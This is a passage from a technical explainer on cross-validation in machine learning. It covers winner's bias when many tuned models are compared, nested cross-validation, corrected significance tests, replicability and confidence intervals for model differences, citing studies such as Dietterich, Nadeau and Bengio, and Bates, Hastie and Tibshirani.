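Choosing the model with the higher score loses the most accuracy on average when the true gap between the two models is about three quarters of the standard deviation of the difference between their scores. Even then, the average loss is only 0.17 times that standard deviation. With partition noise of 0.7 points per score, someone who only wants an accurate model and has two candidates therefore loses less than a fifth of a point on average. The loss can be higher with many candidates, because the best score is more likely to be high by chance.

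This reasoning does not excuse a false claim. A paper that reports a new method as better than an old one is wrong if the order is reversed, even if the gap is small, and other researchers may spend months building on the worse method. The reasoning also does not apply to models that differ in price or speed. If the noise makes a slow model appear half a point better than a fast one of equal accuracy, a user who picks the slow model pays for extra computing and gains no accuracy.

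## What does the noise do when many candidate models are tuned or ranked?

Tuning a model means trying many settings, such as different penalty strengths, and keeping the one with the best cross-validation score. Every score contains noise, and the search tends to select settings whose scores the noise has improved, so the winning score usually overstates the model's performance. The choice is also unstable, because another partition of the data would lead to a different one.

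Picking the model with the highest score becomes less reliable as the number of candidates grows. Suppose one of 50 candidates is truly half a point better than 49 equally good others, and each score has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The best candidate then gets the highest score only 8% of the time, compared with 69% when there are only two candidates. The average loss of accuracy is 0.46 points with 50 candidates and 0.15 with two. If the 50 candidates share a partition and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best one gets the highest score 28% of the time.

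### How much too good is the winner's score?

If all M candidates are equally good and their noise is independent and normal, the winner's score exceeds its true performance, on average, by the expected value of the largest of M random draws from the noise. For 50 candidates that is 2.25 standard deviations, or about 1.6 points when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

Using the same partition for all candidates reduces the excess. When every pair of scores has correlation ρ, part of the noise moves all the scores up or down together. This shared part averages zero and doesn't change the ranking, so it adds nothing to the excess on average. The excess is therefore multiplied by √(1−ρ), which is 0.45 when ρ is 0.8.

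| Equally good candidates | Excess with separate partitions (points) | Excess with shared partitions, correlation 0.8 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, and most of it arises within the first few dozen. It is smaller when the candidates differ in quality, because the clearly worse ones are unlikely to be selected.

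The table covers only partition noise, but the particular dataset also inflates the best score. Suppose 50 equally accurate models are scored on the same 1,000 film reviews, and for any two models, exactly one is correct on 10% of the reviews. Even after averaging over every partition, the best score would be about 1.6 percentage points above the models' true accuracy. Repeating cross-validation cannot reduce this excess, because it comes from sampling variance, which O'Connell and Speiser separate from split noise.

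Normal noise is a fairly mild case. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) derives the largest possible excess for any distribution of noise. For 50 candidates with independent noise of 0.7 points, it is 3.5 points, more than twice the figure for normal noise.

They also measured the excess for eight versions of one language model that differed in prompt and output randomness. With 64 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the winner's score was 3.1 points too high when all eight versions answered every question, and 18.9 points too high when each answered eight questions of its own. The winner was on average 0.4 points worse than the best version in the shared design and 2.5 points worse in the other. Across all their experiments, sharing questions typically made the excess about five times smaller.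 Some of that gain comes from scoring each candidate on more questions, which also means running the models more often. In K-fold cross-validation, the candidates already share all their test observations, whichever partitions they use, so sharing a partition brings a smaller gain.

### Tuned settings that change with the partition

Moss and colleagues tuned a random forest on 1,000 film reviews, repeating five-fold cross-validation with 1,000 different partitions of the same reviews. The selected share of word features ranged from 0.03 to 0.4, almost the whole range of candidates. On the 49,000 reviews they had set aside, the tuned models' accuracy ranged from 71% to 73.5%. The standard error of an accuracy measured on that many reviews is about 0.2 points, so the tuned models really did differ. The selected shares averaged close to the best value, so the problem was their spread, with very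 little bias. When the researchers averaged the scores from ten partitions before choosing, the standard deviation of the selected share fell from 0.043 to 0.022, and the accuracy of the worst tuned model rose from 71.3% to 72.1%.

Cross-validation can choose different settings on different partitions without choosing a bad one. For the neural network that classified tweets, the researchers tried widths from 10 to 90 units in steps of ten. Across partitions, ten-fold cross-validation chose almost uniformly between 30 and 90. The standard deviation of the chosen width was 19.9, and drawing one of those seven widths at random would give 20. Cross-validation therefore did little more than rule out the two smallest networks, probably because the remaining widths performed about equally well. The evidence is clearer for the part-of-speech tagger. Different partitions led to penalty settings of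 10, 50 or 100, but the worst choice lowered accuracy on held-out words by only 0.05 points. The variation is still a problem for anyone trying to reproduce the work or interpret the chosen value.

In *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014) found the same instability on seven chemical datasets of 79 to 4,335 compounds. The task was to predict a property such as toxicity or melting point from numerical descriptions of each molecule. They ran ten-fold cross-validation 50 times for each combination of method and dataset and recorded which setting scored best each time.

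One of their methods, partial least squares, condenses the inputs into a chosen number of components. For the toxicity of 322 compounds, that number ranged from 10 to 15 across the 50 runs and was 13 in 23 of them. For the melting points of 4,126 compounds, it ranged from 34 to 60. The choice was no more stable with the larger dataset, presumably because one component more or less barely changes the error once there are about 40.

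Their remedy is a repeated grid search. It computes the cross-validation error of every setting on each of 50 partitions and picks the setting with the lowest average error, or the simplest one if several tie. The final model is trained on all the data with that setting. For the melting points, this gave 47 components, which only eight of the 50 single runs had chosen.

Some researchers guard against noisy choices with the one-standard-error rule, which selects the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the best model's. Krstajic and colleagues point out that repeating cross-validation shrinks the standard error until the rule has no effect, so the rule would need a new definition for repeated cross-validation.

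### Overfitting the selection criterion

Tuning a model for too long can also increase its true error. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, generated 1,000 datasets of 64 observations each. On each dataset they tuned a kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the similarity between observations, by adjusting its settings step by step to lower the four-fold cross-validation error. That error fell throughout the search. The true error, which they could compute because they had generated the data, fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then rose slowly, because the later steps fitted the settings to peculiarities of the 64 observations.

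The same thing happened on real data. The researchers compared two versions of the method on 13 benchmark datasets: a simple one that measures similarity with one scale for all inputs, and a flexible one with a separate scale for each. The flexible version can match the simple one by making all its scales equal, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. But it was significantly worse on most of the datasets and significantly better on only one. On the heart-disease data, with 13 inputs and 170 training patients, the flexible version had a lower cross-validation error but a higher test error, 22.8% against 16.7% for the simple version.

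For this comparison, Cawley and Talbot used leave-one-out cross-validation, which has no internal variability. The search had overfitted the dataset itself, and reshuffling would not have prevented that. Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance matters at least as much as low bias in a score meant for tuning, which agrees with Rodríguez, Pérez and Lozano's argument about choosing between classifiers.

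*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed the published records of several large tuning studies to measure how often this happens in ordinary tuning. It defines overtuning as a search replacing a setting with one that scores better in validation but does worse on new data. About 60% of searches showed no overtuning. In about 10% it was severe, and the final setting did worse on new data than the first one tried. These percentages exclude the searches in which tuning hardly improved on the first setting, which were more than a third of the total.

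In a closer analysis of 14,400 searches, the odds of overtuning were 25% lower with five-fold cross-validation than with a single held-out set, and 38% lower with five repetitions of it. Using 5,000 observations instead of 500 lowered the odds by 47%. The learning algorithm mattered more than any of these. The odds for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, were five times those for a penalised linear model.

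### Nested cross-validation

Since the winning score is too good, it cannot also serve as an estimate of how the tuned model will perform. Nested cross-validation gets a fair estimate by keeping the data for choosing apart from the data for scoring:

1. Split the data into outer folds and set the first one aside.
2. Run the whole tuning procedure on the remaining data, with its own inner cross-validation, and choose a setting.
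3. Train a model with that setting on all the remaining data and score it on the outer fold.
4. Do the same for every other outer fold, and average the scores.

In nested cross-validation, an outer fold plays no part in choosing the setting that it tests, so selection does not inflate the average score across the outer folds. The outer rounds may choose different settings, so this average measures the tuning procedure rather than any single setting. To get a final model, the researcher runs the tuning procedure once more on all the data. With 50 settings, ten outer folds and ten inner folds, nested cross-validation needs about 5,000 model fits, ten times as many as ordinary tuning.

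Cawley and Talbot measured the bias from tuning a model once on all the data and then cross-validating it with those settings fixed, a shortcut they had seen in published studies. Using kernel ridge regression on the 13 benchmarks, they compared the shortcut with tuning afresh inside every fold. The shortcut gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 points (median 0.2), although there were only two settings to tune. The bias was largest on the breast-cancer data, where the error was 26.3% with the shortcut and 27.5% without it. Three different classifiers, all tuned properly, were within about 0.2 points of each other on those data.

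A nested cross-validation score also depends on the partition. Krstajic and colleagues repeated the whole nested procedure 50 times on a dataset of 79 compounds, predicting which ones cross from the blood into the brain, and the error ranged from about 13% to 23%. They take this as the range in which the model's error on new compounds may lie, which is doubtful because all 50 runs used the same 79 compounds. For an error rate of about 17%, the standard error from the draw of compounds alone is roughly 4 points, while the range over 50 partitions suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points. The range therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty, and it would also widen with more partitions.

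Nested cross-validation does not help against faults in the data, such as the unrepresentative patients, wrong labels and one person's records split across outer folds listed in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers. It also does not protect against researchers who look at the outer scores, change their method and run it again. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) describes a precaution against this. The researchers used nested cross-validation to choose among prediction pipelines, but did all their development on 2,121 of the 4,242 people in their data. They plan to run the finished procedure once on the other half.

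### Does selection change the ranking of tuned models?

Tuning one model more than another can change their ranking because it inflates their scores by different amounts. Suppose a researcher tries 200 settings for a new method and ten for the old one. If all the settings are equally good and their scores have independent noise of 0.7 points, the new method gains an advantage of 0.8 points from selection alone, about the size of many published improvements.

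The same tuning protocol can also lower the measured error of some methods more than others. Cawley and Talbot examined a then-popular protocol in which researchers tune on the first five training sets of a benchmark and use the median settings for every training set, including those five. Taking the median averages out some of the tuning noise, so it favors methods whose tuning is noisy. On the heart-disease data, the protocol lowered the error of kernel ridge regression by 1.0 points and that of a Gaussian process classifier by 0.3. When both methods were properly tuned, their errors were within 0.1 points of each other.

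Newer evidence is more reassuring. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of choosing settings directly on the test data. They tuned eight networks on each of five image and language benchmarks, trying 30 random settings per network on each of 30 random splits. Choosing on the test set raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points. In 35 of the 40 cases, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

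Tuning every network on the test set left the ranking by average accuracy unchanged on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, one neighbouring pair swapped places, and those networks were only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart. Tuning just one network on the test set moved it above at least one other in 18 of the 40 cases.

These rankings average 30 runs, and most studies have far fewer. Within a single run, tuning every network on the test set reordered 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs on average, depending on the benchmark. Two runs without test-set tuning ordered 2.5 to 7.2 pairs differently. Equal tuning on the test set therefore distorted the order less than relying on one run did. This does not contradict Cawley and Talbot's comparison, because the networks all had the same number of settings to try and most were further apart than their classifiers.

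### Fresh splits for every setting

Tuning software normally scores every setting on the same split, for the same reason that researchers should compare two models on the same partitions. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues found in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) that drawing a fresh split for each setting often leads to a better final model.

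The experiments tuned four learning algorithms on samples of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 observations from ten datasets. Each run tried 500 random settings and scored the chosen one on 5,000 other observations. Reshuffling the splits gave a large gain when tuning used a single held-out set of 20%. With reshuffling, this method often did as well as five-fold cross-validation, which needs five times as many model fits. Reshuffling made almost no difference to five-fold cross-validation.

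An invented example shows how fresh splits can help. Suppose 50 settings have a true accuracy of 80% and 50 settings of a different kind have 79%. Settings of the same kind make the same mistakes, so they share the same noise on any one split. This noise has a standard deviation of one point for each kind and is independent between the two kinds.

- With a single shared split, the search in effect compares two numbers. The worse kind wins 24% of the time.
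- With a fresh split for each setting, both kinds get 50 independent chances of a lucky score. The best of 50 is about 2.25 points too high for either kind, so the luck nearly balances out. The worse kind wins only 6% of the time.

A single shared split can favour a whole region of bad settings at once, and fresh splits reduce that risk. But if all 100 settings share the same noise, a shared split gives the right answer every time, while fresh splits still fail 6% of the time. This matches the theory of Nagler and colleagues, in which fresh splits help when many settings are nearly as good as the best and the noise differs between distant settings, and hurt when the noise mostly moves all scores together.

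This result is therefore compatible with the case for shared partitions. Comparing two finished models means estimating a single difference, in which shared noise cancels. Tuning involves many candidates, and confusing several good neighbours does little harm because any of them would be an acceptable choice.

In large samples, reshuffling the partition makes little difference to K-fold cross-validation, because the leading part of the noise does not depend on the partition. The remaining noise comes from the partition's effect on training, which the theory leaves out. This noise is not negligible for a small dataset and an unstable learner, such as the film-review forest with its 0.7 points, but the experiments give no strong reason to reshuffle.

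Fresh splits also make the winner's score less trustworthy. In the example, the winner's score exceeds the best true accuracy by about 2.3 points with fresh splits and 0.2 points with a shared split. Schneider and colleagues found the same trade-off in the real searches that used a single held-out set and AUC. Reshuffling improved the final model's AUC by about 0.006 but widened the gap between its validation score and its score on new data by 0.055.

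The benefit of reshuffling also depends on the metric. Nagler and colleagues found that reshuffling usually made the final model worse on small samples when the metric was log loss, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. Schneider and colleagues found that, across all the metrics and splitting methods in the same data, reshuffling raised the odds of overtuning by about 4%.

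## Can significance tests and confidence intervals tell a real difference from noise?

A significance test compares the measured difference between two models with the differences that noise alone would produce. The usual test underestimates the noise in cross-validation scores, so it can indicate a difference where none exists. The known corrections are only approximate.

### The t-test on fold scores

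Suppose a researcher runs ten-fold cross-validation on two models with the same partition and subtracts one model's score from the other's in each fold. The ten differences average 1.0 point and have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The paired t-test divides the average by its estimated standard error, 2.0/√10 = 0.63 points, which gives t = 1.58. With ten differences, t must exceed 2.26 to be significant at the 5% level, so this result is not significant.

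Dividing by √10 assumes the ten differences are independent, but fold scores are not. With 1,000 observations, any two of the ten training sets share 800 of their 900 observations.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses a nearest-neighbour classifier to show how one fold's score can depend on another's. The data contain a large cluster of one class and a small cluster of the other, split into two folds. If the whole small cluster lands in one fold, both models score poorly. One has never seen the small class and misclassifies all of it, while the other may wrongly match its test points to points in the small cluster. If the small cluster is split evenly, both models score well. Because the two scores rise and fall together, their agreement does not show that either is accurate.

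### Why one run cannot reveal its own variance

Bengio and Grandvalet, in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, wrote the variance of the score as a sum of three parts. With n observations and folds of size m = n/K, it is

variance = σ²/n + ((m−1)/n) × ω + ((n−m)/n) × γ.

- σ² is the variance of the loss on one test observation.
- ω is the covariance between the losses on two observations in the same fold, which the same model predicts.
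- γ is the covariance between the losses on two observations in different folds. Their models share most of their training data, and each observation helped to train the model that predicts the other.

The formula also holds for the difference between two models if the loss is replaced by the difference in loss. With 1,000 observations and ten folds, the three weights are 0.001, 0.099 and 0.9, so even a tiny covariance between folds can matter a lot. If σ² is 1 and the between-fold covariance γ is only 0.001, the third term is 0.0009, nearly as large as the first term of 0.001.

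The t-test misses part of this variance. It estimates the variance of the average by dividing the variance between the fold scores by K. Covariance shared by all the folds moves their scores together, so it does not show up as variation between them. On average, the t-test's estimate is too small by exactly γ. If γ is negative, the estimate is too large and the test is too cautious.

The obvious remedy is to estimate γ from the same run and add it back. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimate can do this without bias for every population and algorithm. The argument is short:

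1. One run gives n losses. From them a researcher can compute the average squared loss, the average product of two losses in the same fold, and the average product of two losses in different folds.
2. The expected values of these averages are σ² + μ², ω + μ² and γ + μ², where μ is the unknown expected loss.
3. To reproduce the variance formula, the three averages need the weights 1/n, (m−1)/n and (n−m)/n.
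4. These weights add up to 1, so the total includes an unwanted μ². Removing it would require weights that add up to 0, which is impossible with the weights in step 3.

Bengio and Grandvalet also ruled out estimates that use the losses in other ways. The variance is hard to estimate because the cross-validation score is a single draw from its distribution. If μ were known to be zero, as a test of no difference assumes, the squared score would be an unbiased estimate of the variance. But dividing the score by the square root of that estimate always gives 1 or −1, so the estimate is useless for a test. Additional partitions do not solve the problem, because they reuse the same dataset.

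They measured the three parts of the variance for a linear regression with 30 inputs and ten folds. With clean data, γ contributed a large part of the variance in small samples and little in large ones. When 5% of the observations were outliers, with inputs ten times as spread out, γ contributed about as much as σ² even with 20 observations per coefficient.

### The corrected t-test

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, replaced the unknown covariance with a guess. Suppose a researcher has S scores from random train-test splits, any two of which have correlation ρ. If s² is the variance among the S scores, an unbiased estimate of the variance of their average is

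s² × (1/S + ρ/(1−ρ)).

The t-test uses only 1/S and omits the second term, ρ/(1 − ρ). Nadeau and Bengio set ρ to the share of the data in the test set, which makes this term equal to the test size divided by the training size, or 1/9 for ten folds.

The table shows both tests applied to an average difference of 1.0 point, assuming the standard deviation of the fold differences stays at 2.0 points when the researcher repeats the procedure.

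| Runs of ten-fold cross-validation | t needed for significance | Uncorrected t | Corrected t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.26 | 1.58 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 2.09 | 2.24 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 5.0 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 15.8 | 1.49 |

Without the correction, a second run makes the difference significant, and ten runs bring the p-value below 0.00001, even though the dataset and the measured difference have not changed. The uncorrected test treats 100 overlapping scores as independent, so a researcher can make almost any difference significant by adding runs.

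The corrected t cannot exceed 1.5 in this example, however many runs the researcher adds. With ten runs, the difference would have to be about 1.4 points to be significant, and many papers report gains of under one point.

The correction is approximate because the guess for ρ assumes that the loss on a test observation depends on how many observations trained the model but not on which ones. For an unstable learner, the true correlation may be higher or lower than the guess. In the example with ten runs, a true ρ of 0.05 would give t = 2.00, which is just significant, and a true ρ of 0.2 would give t = 0.98.

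Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction for independent random splits, whose test sets can overlap, but the test sets in a single K-fold run never do. If the choice of training observations made no difference, the ten fold scores would be uncorrelated and the ordinary t-test would be right. The correction would then make the variance estimate 2.1 times too large. It is more accurate for repeated cross-validation. For ten runs of ten folds, it multiplies s² by 0.121, and the exact multiplier under the same assumption is 0.110.

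Nadeau and Bengio checked the method on 500 samples of 300 observations from a letter-recognition dataset, using a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The uncorrected test on random splits rejected true hypotheses far more often than the intended 10%. The corrected test rejected them about 10% of the time or slightly less. Using more than 15 splits did little to improve the test's ability to detect a real difference (its power).

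Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a slower method that avoids guessing ρ. It divides the data into two halves and computes a complete score on each. Because the halves share no observations, half of the squared difference between the two scores is an unbiased estimate of the variance for a dataset half the size. The variance is usually larger for smaller datasets, so the test is conservative. This does not contradict Bengio and Grandvalet's proof, since the estimate is for a smaller dataset. Nadeau and Bengio found that five to ten random divisions into halves were enough.

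### How often do the tests find differences that do not exist?

Dietterich compared five significance tests on simulated and real learning algorithms. In the simulations, both algorithms had the same overall error rate, but each did better on a different half of the population. A test set that happened to contain more observations from one half would therefore favour the algorithm that did better there.

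Dietterich advised against ever using two of the five tests he compared because they gave so many false positives. These were the t-test on random train-test splits and a test that treated the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets, although both models had been tested on the same observations. The t-test on ten folds had a somewhat raised false-positive rate but was the most powerful of the five.

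The remaining two tests had acceptable false-positive rates. McNemar's test trains each model once and uses only the test observations that exactly one of them classifies correctly. With 1,000 test observations and 100 such disagreements, one model must be correct on at least 61 of the 100 for significance at the 5% level, which is an accuracy gap of 2.2 percentage points. The test takes little compute, but it doesn't account for how much the result would change with other training data.

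Dietterich designed the last test, 5×2 cv, to include that variation. It runs two-fold cross-validation five times. The two training sets in each run share no observations, which reduces the dependence between folds, but each model trains on only half of the data. The test divides the difference from one fold of the first run by a standard deviation estimated from all five runs. Dietterich had found that the average over all folds was occasionally far from the truth, which produced the false positives, and that using a single fold in the numerator avoided this. Using more than five runs raised the false-positive rate again.

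Dietterich recommended 5×2 cv for algorithms that are fast enough to run ten times and McNemar's test for those that can run only once. However, because of the choice of numerator in the 5×2 cv test, numbering the folds differently can change the result. Alpaydin (1999) noticed this problem in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* and proposed a version that combines several of the statistics. It had fewer false positives and more power than the original test in simulations.

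Bouckaert (2004), in *Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments*, measured false positives for several ways of using repeated cross-validation. He compared naive Bayes with the decision-tree learner C4.5 on 1,000 datasets of 300 observations drawn from each of four artificial populations. In the first population, neither algorithm had an advantage, so every significant result was a false positive. In the second, C4.5 was 2.8 percentage points more accurate.

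The table gives results at the 5% level for a rank test, which uses the order of the differences instead of their exact sizes. Bouckaert reports that the t-test behaves similarly. The last column gives the lowest chance, across populations, that two experiments on the same data with different random splits reach the same verdict.

| Data for the test | False positives | Found the 2.8-point difference | Same verdict on new splits |
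|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random splits | 14.8% | 27.9% | 67% |
| One ten-fold run | 11.0% | 23.2% | 73% |
| All 100 differences from ten runs | 55.2% | 71.5% | 81% |
| One average for each run | 59.8% | 78.9% | 78% |
| One average for each fold number | 50.5% | 68.3% | 79% |
| Sorted averages | 4.1% | 20.2% | 90% |

These results agree well with the corrected t-test for repeated cross-validation. If its variance is right, an uncorrected t-test on the differences from 100 folds should give false positives 57% of the time, and Bouckaert measured 55.2%. For a single run, the predicted rate is 15% and the measured rate is 11.0%, which fits the argument that the correction is too strong for one run.

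Averaging within each run gives the worst result. The ten averages come from one dataset and differ only because of internal variability. The test therefore compares the difference between the models with partition noise and leaves out the sampling variance, which is usually larger.

The last row uses Bouckaert's own method. It sorts the ten fold differences within each run, averages the ten largest (one from each run), then the ten second-largest, and so on. This always produces ten values, so extra runs cannot inflate the sample size. If the fold differences in the earlier example are normally distributed, t would settle at about 1.7. The method keeps false positives near 5%, but it detects a real advantage of 2.8 points in only about a fifth of the datasets.

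### Does the verdict survive another partition?

A test with a 5% false positive rate can still give two researchers different answers on the same data if they partition it differently. In *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, Bouckaert and Frank (2004) argue that a test's replicability matters as well as its false positive rate. They consider replicability low if the test's outcome depends strongly on the random partition.

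In the table, two ten-fold cross-validation experiments on the same data gave the same result only 73% of the time in the worst population, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Using sorted averages raised this to 90%. However, a test can give consistent results and still be inaccurate. The test that used all 100 differences gave the same result 81% of the time, but gave false positives in more than half of the datasets.

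Bouckaert also compared three pairs of algorithms on 27 public datasets. Each of the 81 comparisons used ten experiments, and each experiment used ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation with sorted averages and a t-test. In 11 comparisons, the ten experiments did not all give the same result, even though each had fitted 100 models per algorithm. On a breast-cancer dataset, for example, the difference between C4.5 and a nearest-neighbour classifier was significant in four of the ten experiments.

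Recommendations differ. Bouckaert prefers sorted averages, which control false positives without a variance correction. Demšar (2006) reports in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* that Bouckaert and Frank found the 5×2 cv test unsatisfactory and chose the corrected t-test.

### Does it survive new data?

Repartitioning the same data is a weaker test of a result than using a new dataset. In *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, Berrar (2024) asks how likely a significant result is to be significant again, in the same direction, if someone repeats the experiment with new data from the same population.

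Berrar's formula calculates how often a repeat experiment would exceed the significance threshold, using the corrected t from the first experiment as the best estimate of the true effect. With ten folds, a result exactly at the 5% threshold (t = 2.26) has a replication probability of 0.52, because a repeat with the same true effect lands above the threshold about as often as below it. A replication probability of 0.95 requires a first p-value of about 0.003.

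| First p-value | Estimated replication probability | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.05 to 1.00 |
| 0.0028 | 0.95 | 0.42 to 1.00 |

The intervals are wide, so a single experiment gives little information about the true effect. The estimates are also likely to be optimistic for published results, because their measured differences tend to be larger than the true ones.

Berrar tested the formula by comparing two identical support vector machines, one of which was given the correct labels of a few test observations. Each setting used 1,000 new datasets of 1,000 observations. When that model received 3% of the labels, the average t corresponded to a p-value of 0.034. The formula predicted that 60% of repeats would be significant, and 50% were. With 4%, the p-value was 0.021, and the predicted and actual rates were 71% and 70%.

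### What should a confidence interval cover?

A confidence interval uses the same variance estimate as a test, so it has the same problem. The analyst also has to specify which true value the interval is meant to contain. It could be the error of the model trained on all the data, the average error of the learning algorithm, or the average true error of the K models fitted in that run. O'Connell and Speiser note that a widely used interval, which takes its width from the spread of the individual test losses, is valid for the third target. That target changes with every shuffle because each new partition produces K different models.

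Stephen Bates, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani (2024), in *Cross-validation: What Does It Estimate and How Well Does It Do It?*, designed intervals for the error of the model trained on the data at hand. They call the procedure nested cross-validation, but it differs from the nested procedure for tuning, because the inner rounds do not choose any settings:

1. Set one fold aside and run ordinary cross-validation on the other K−1 folds. This gives an inner score.
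2. Train one model on all K−1 folds and test it on the fold set aside. This gives an outer score, which is an unbiased measurement of that model's true error.
3. Square the difference between the two scores. On average, the result is the squared error of the inner score plus the noise in the outer score.
4. Estimate the noise in the outer score from the spread of its test losses, and subtract it.
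5. Do the same for every fold and for many partitions, and average the results.

The average estimates how far a cross-validation score typically falls from the true error of the model trained on the same data. Its square root, after a small adjustment for the missing fold, sets the width of the interval. Step 3 works because the outer fold was not used to compute the inner score or train the model. The procedure avoids the impossibility proof much as Nadeau and Bengio's halves do, by estimating the error for a slightly smaller dataset.

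In simulations, these intervals contained the true error about as often as intended in many cases where the usual intervals failed. However, they take more computing time. With ten folds, each partition needs at least 55 different models, so averaging over 200 partitions would take at least 11,000 fits.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani also proved that, for ordinary least-squares regression, the cross-validation score estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets from the same population, not the error of the particular fitted model. An interval for the fitted model's error therefore has to allow for the difference between these two errors.

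### Two stable models, one unstable comparison

The simpler interval, based on the spread of the test losses, can be accurate for each of two models but badly wrong for the difference between them. This happened when Bayle and colleagues compared two LASSO regressions with slightly different penalties.

The interval is the cross-validated score plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the test losses, divided by √n. It treats the losses as independent, which is safe if the choice of training data adds very little noise compared with the choice of test data. An earlier paper from the same group proved that the interval is valid for large samples when the following ratio goes to zero:

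relative instability = n × (average squared change in the loss when one training observation is replaced) / (variance of the loss between test observations).

The changes exclude any shift that is the same for all test observations. The table shows how the parts of the ratio behave as the dataset grows. The first two rows are for soft-thresholding, a close relative of the LASSO. It moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. The last row comes from simulations of ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients smoothly.

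| What is scored | Variance between test observations | Squared effect of one training observation | Relative instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soft-thresholding model | constant | 1/n² | 1/n |
| Difference between two soft-thresholding models | 1/n² | at least 1/n^2.5 | at least √n |
| Difference between two ridge regressions | 1/n² | 1/n⁴ | 1/n |

Only the difference between two soft-thresholding models has a ratio that grows with more data, as the difference between two LASSO regressions does.

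The difference between the two models is sensitive to single training observations because of the inputs that have no real effect on the outcome. Their least-squares coefficients are pure noise, with a spread of about 1/√n, and soft-thresholding sets a coefficient to zero if it falls below a cutoff of similar size. Replacing one training observation moves a coefficient by about 1/n, so it crosses the cutoff with a probability of about 1/√n. When it does, the difference between the models jumps by about 1/n, so the average squared jump is about 1/√n × 1/n², or 1/n^2.5. The coefficient of an input with a real effect stays far above the cutoff, so replacing one observation barely changes the difference between the models.

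The simulations used ten inputs, four of which affected the outcome, and ten-fold cross-validation on datasets of 100 to 100,000 observations. Bayle and colleagues plotted actual coverage against every intended level for the datasets of 100,000 observations. The intervals for a single LASSO model had close to the intended coverage, but those for the difference between two LASSO models had much lower coverage than intended.

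Their formulas give a rough estimate of the shortfall for large samples. The six irrelevant inputs contribute nothing to the difference on average over training sets, because their coefficients are as often positive as negative. The variance in the interval's formula therefore reflects only the four relevant inputs, although the irrelevant ones do contribute in any single run. The actual variance of the cross-validated difference is about 4.4 times the variance in the formula, so a nominal 95% interval would cover the true difference about 65% of the time.

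A researcher would have to estimate the variance from the test losses. That estimate includes part of the contribution of the irrelevant inputs and is about 2.4 times the variance in the formula, which would raise the coverage to about 85%. In the simulations, too, the estimated variance was larger than the variance in the formula but smaller than the actual variance. The interval's coverage stays too low even with more data.

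### When the intervals do hold

The conditions that make these intervals trustworthy are fairly clear in theory, though hard to check in practice.

For a single model, a confidence interval covers the expected error as often as it should if the learner is stable and the dataset is large enough. As Bayle and colleagues report, Bates and his co-authors found that even a simple linear regression may need a large sample for this.

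For a difference between two models, the result depends on whether the models become alike as the dataset grows. If they approach different prediction rules, the variance of their difference usually does not shrink to zero, and ordinary stability is enough. O'Connell and Speiser reach a similar condition for intervals around the expected error at the training size. The leading part of the variance must stay above zero, and the researcher needs a consistent estimate of it. A LASSO and a decision tree that make different mistakes can satisfy this condition, but neighbouring settings of one algorithm often will not.

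Comparisons between neighbouring settings can still be sound if the algorithm's output changes smoothly with its data. In the simulations, two ridge regressions with slightly different penalties were relatively stable. Two soft-thresholding models were too when all ten inputs had a real effect, but a single irrelevant input is enough to break this stability, and researchers usually choose the LASSO because they expect irrelevant inputs.

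Bayle and colleagues also offer an interval for the difference that only requires each model to be stable on its own. It starts from a 97.5% interval for each model's error. The lower end of the new interval is the first model's lower end minus the second's upper end, and the upper end is the first model's upper end minus the second's lower end. For large samples, this interval covers the true difference at least 95% of the time.

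But this interval does not account for the correlation between the two scores, which makes a paired comparison precise. In a simulated dataset of 1,000 observations, where each model's squared error is about 100, it would extend about 20 either side of the measured difference, whereas the unreliable interval would extend about 0.003. An interval that wide is of no use for ranking two nearly identical models. Bayle and colleagues leave open whether a narrower interval can be valid when each model is stable but their difference is not.

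## How much does repeating cross-validation help, and what does it leave?

Averaging repeated cross-validation runs reduces partition noise. In the film-review experiment of Moss and colleagues, averaging ten five-fold runs cut the standard deviation over partitions from 0.700 points to 0.233. If two laboratories each make one run on the same reviews, their accuracies differ by more than a point about 31% of the time, compared with about 0.2% if each averages ten runs.

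Under the two-part variance formula, averaging J runs divides internal variability by J and leaves the sampling variance unchanged. The second column below gives the spreads that Moss and colleagues measured. The third adds a sampling standard deviation of 1.42 points, the binomial estimate for a model with 72% accuracy on 1,000 reviews.

| Runs of five-fold cross-validation | Standard deviation over partitions (points) | Total standard deviation (points) |
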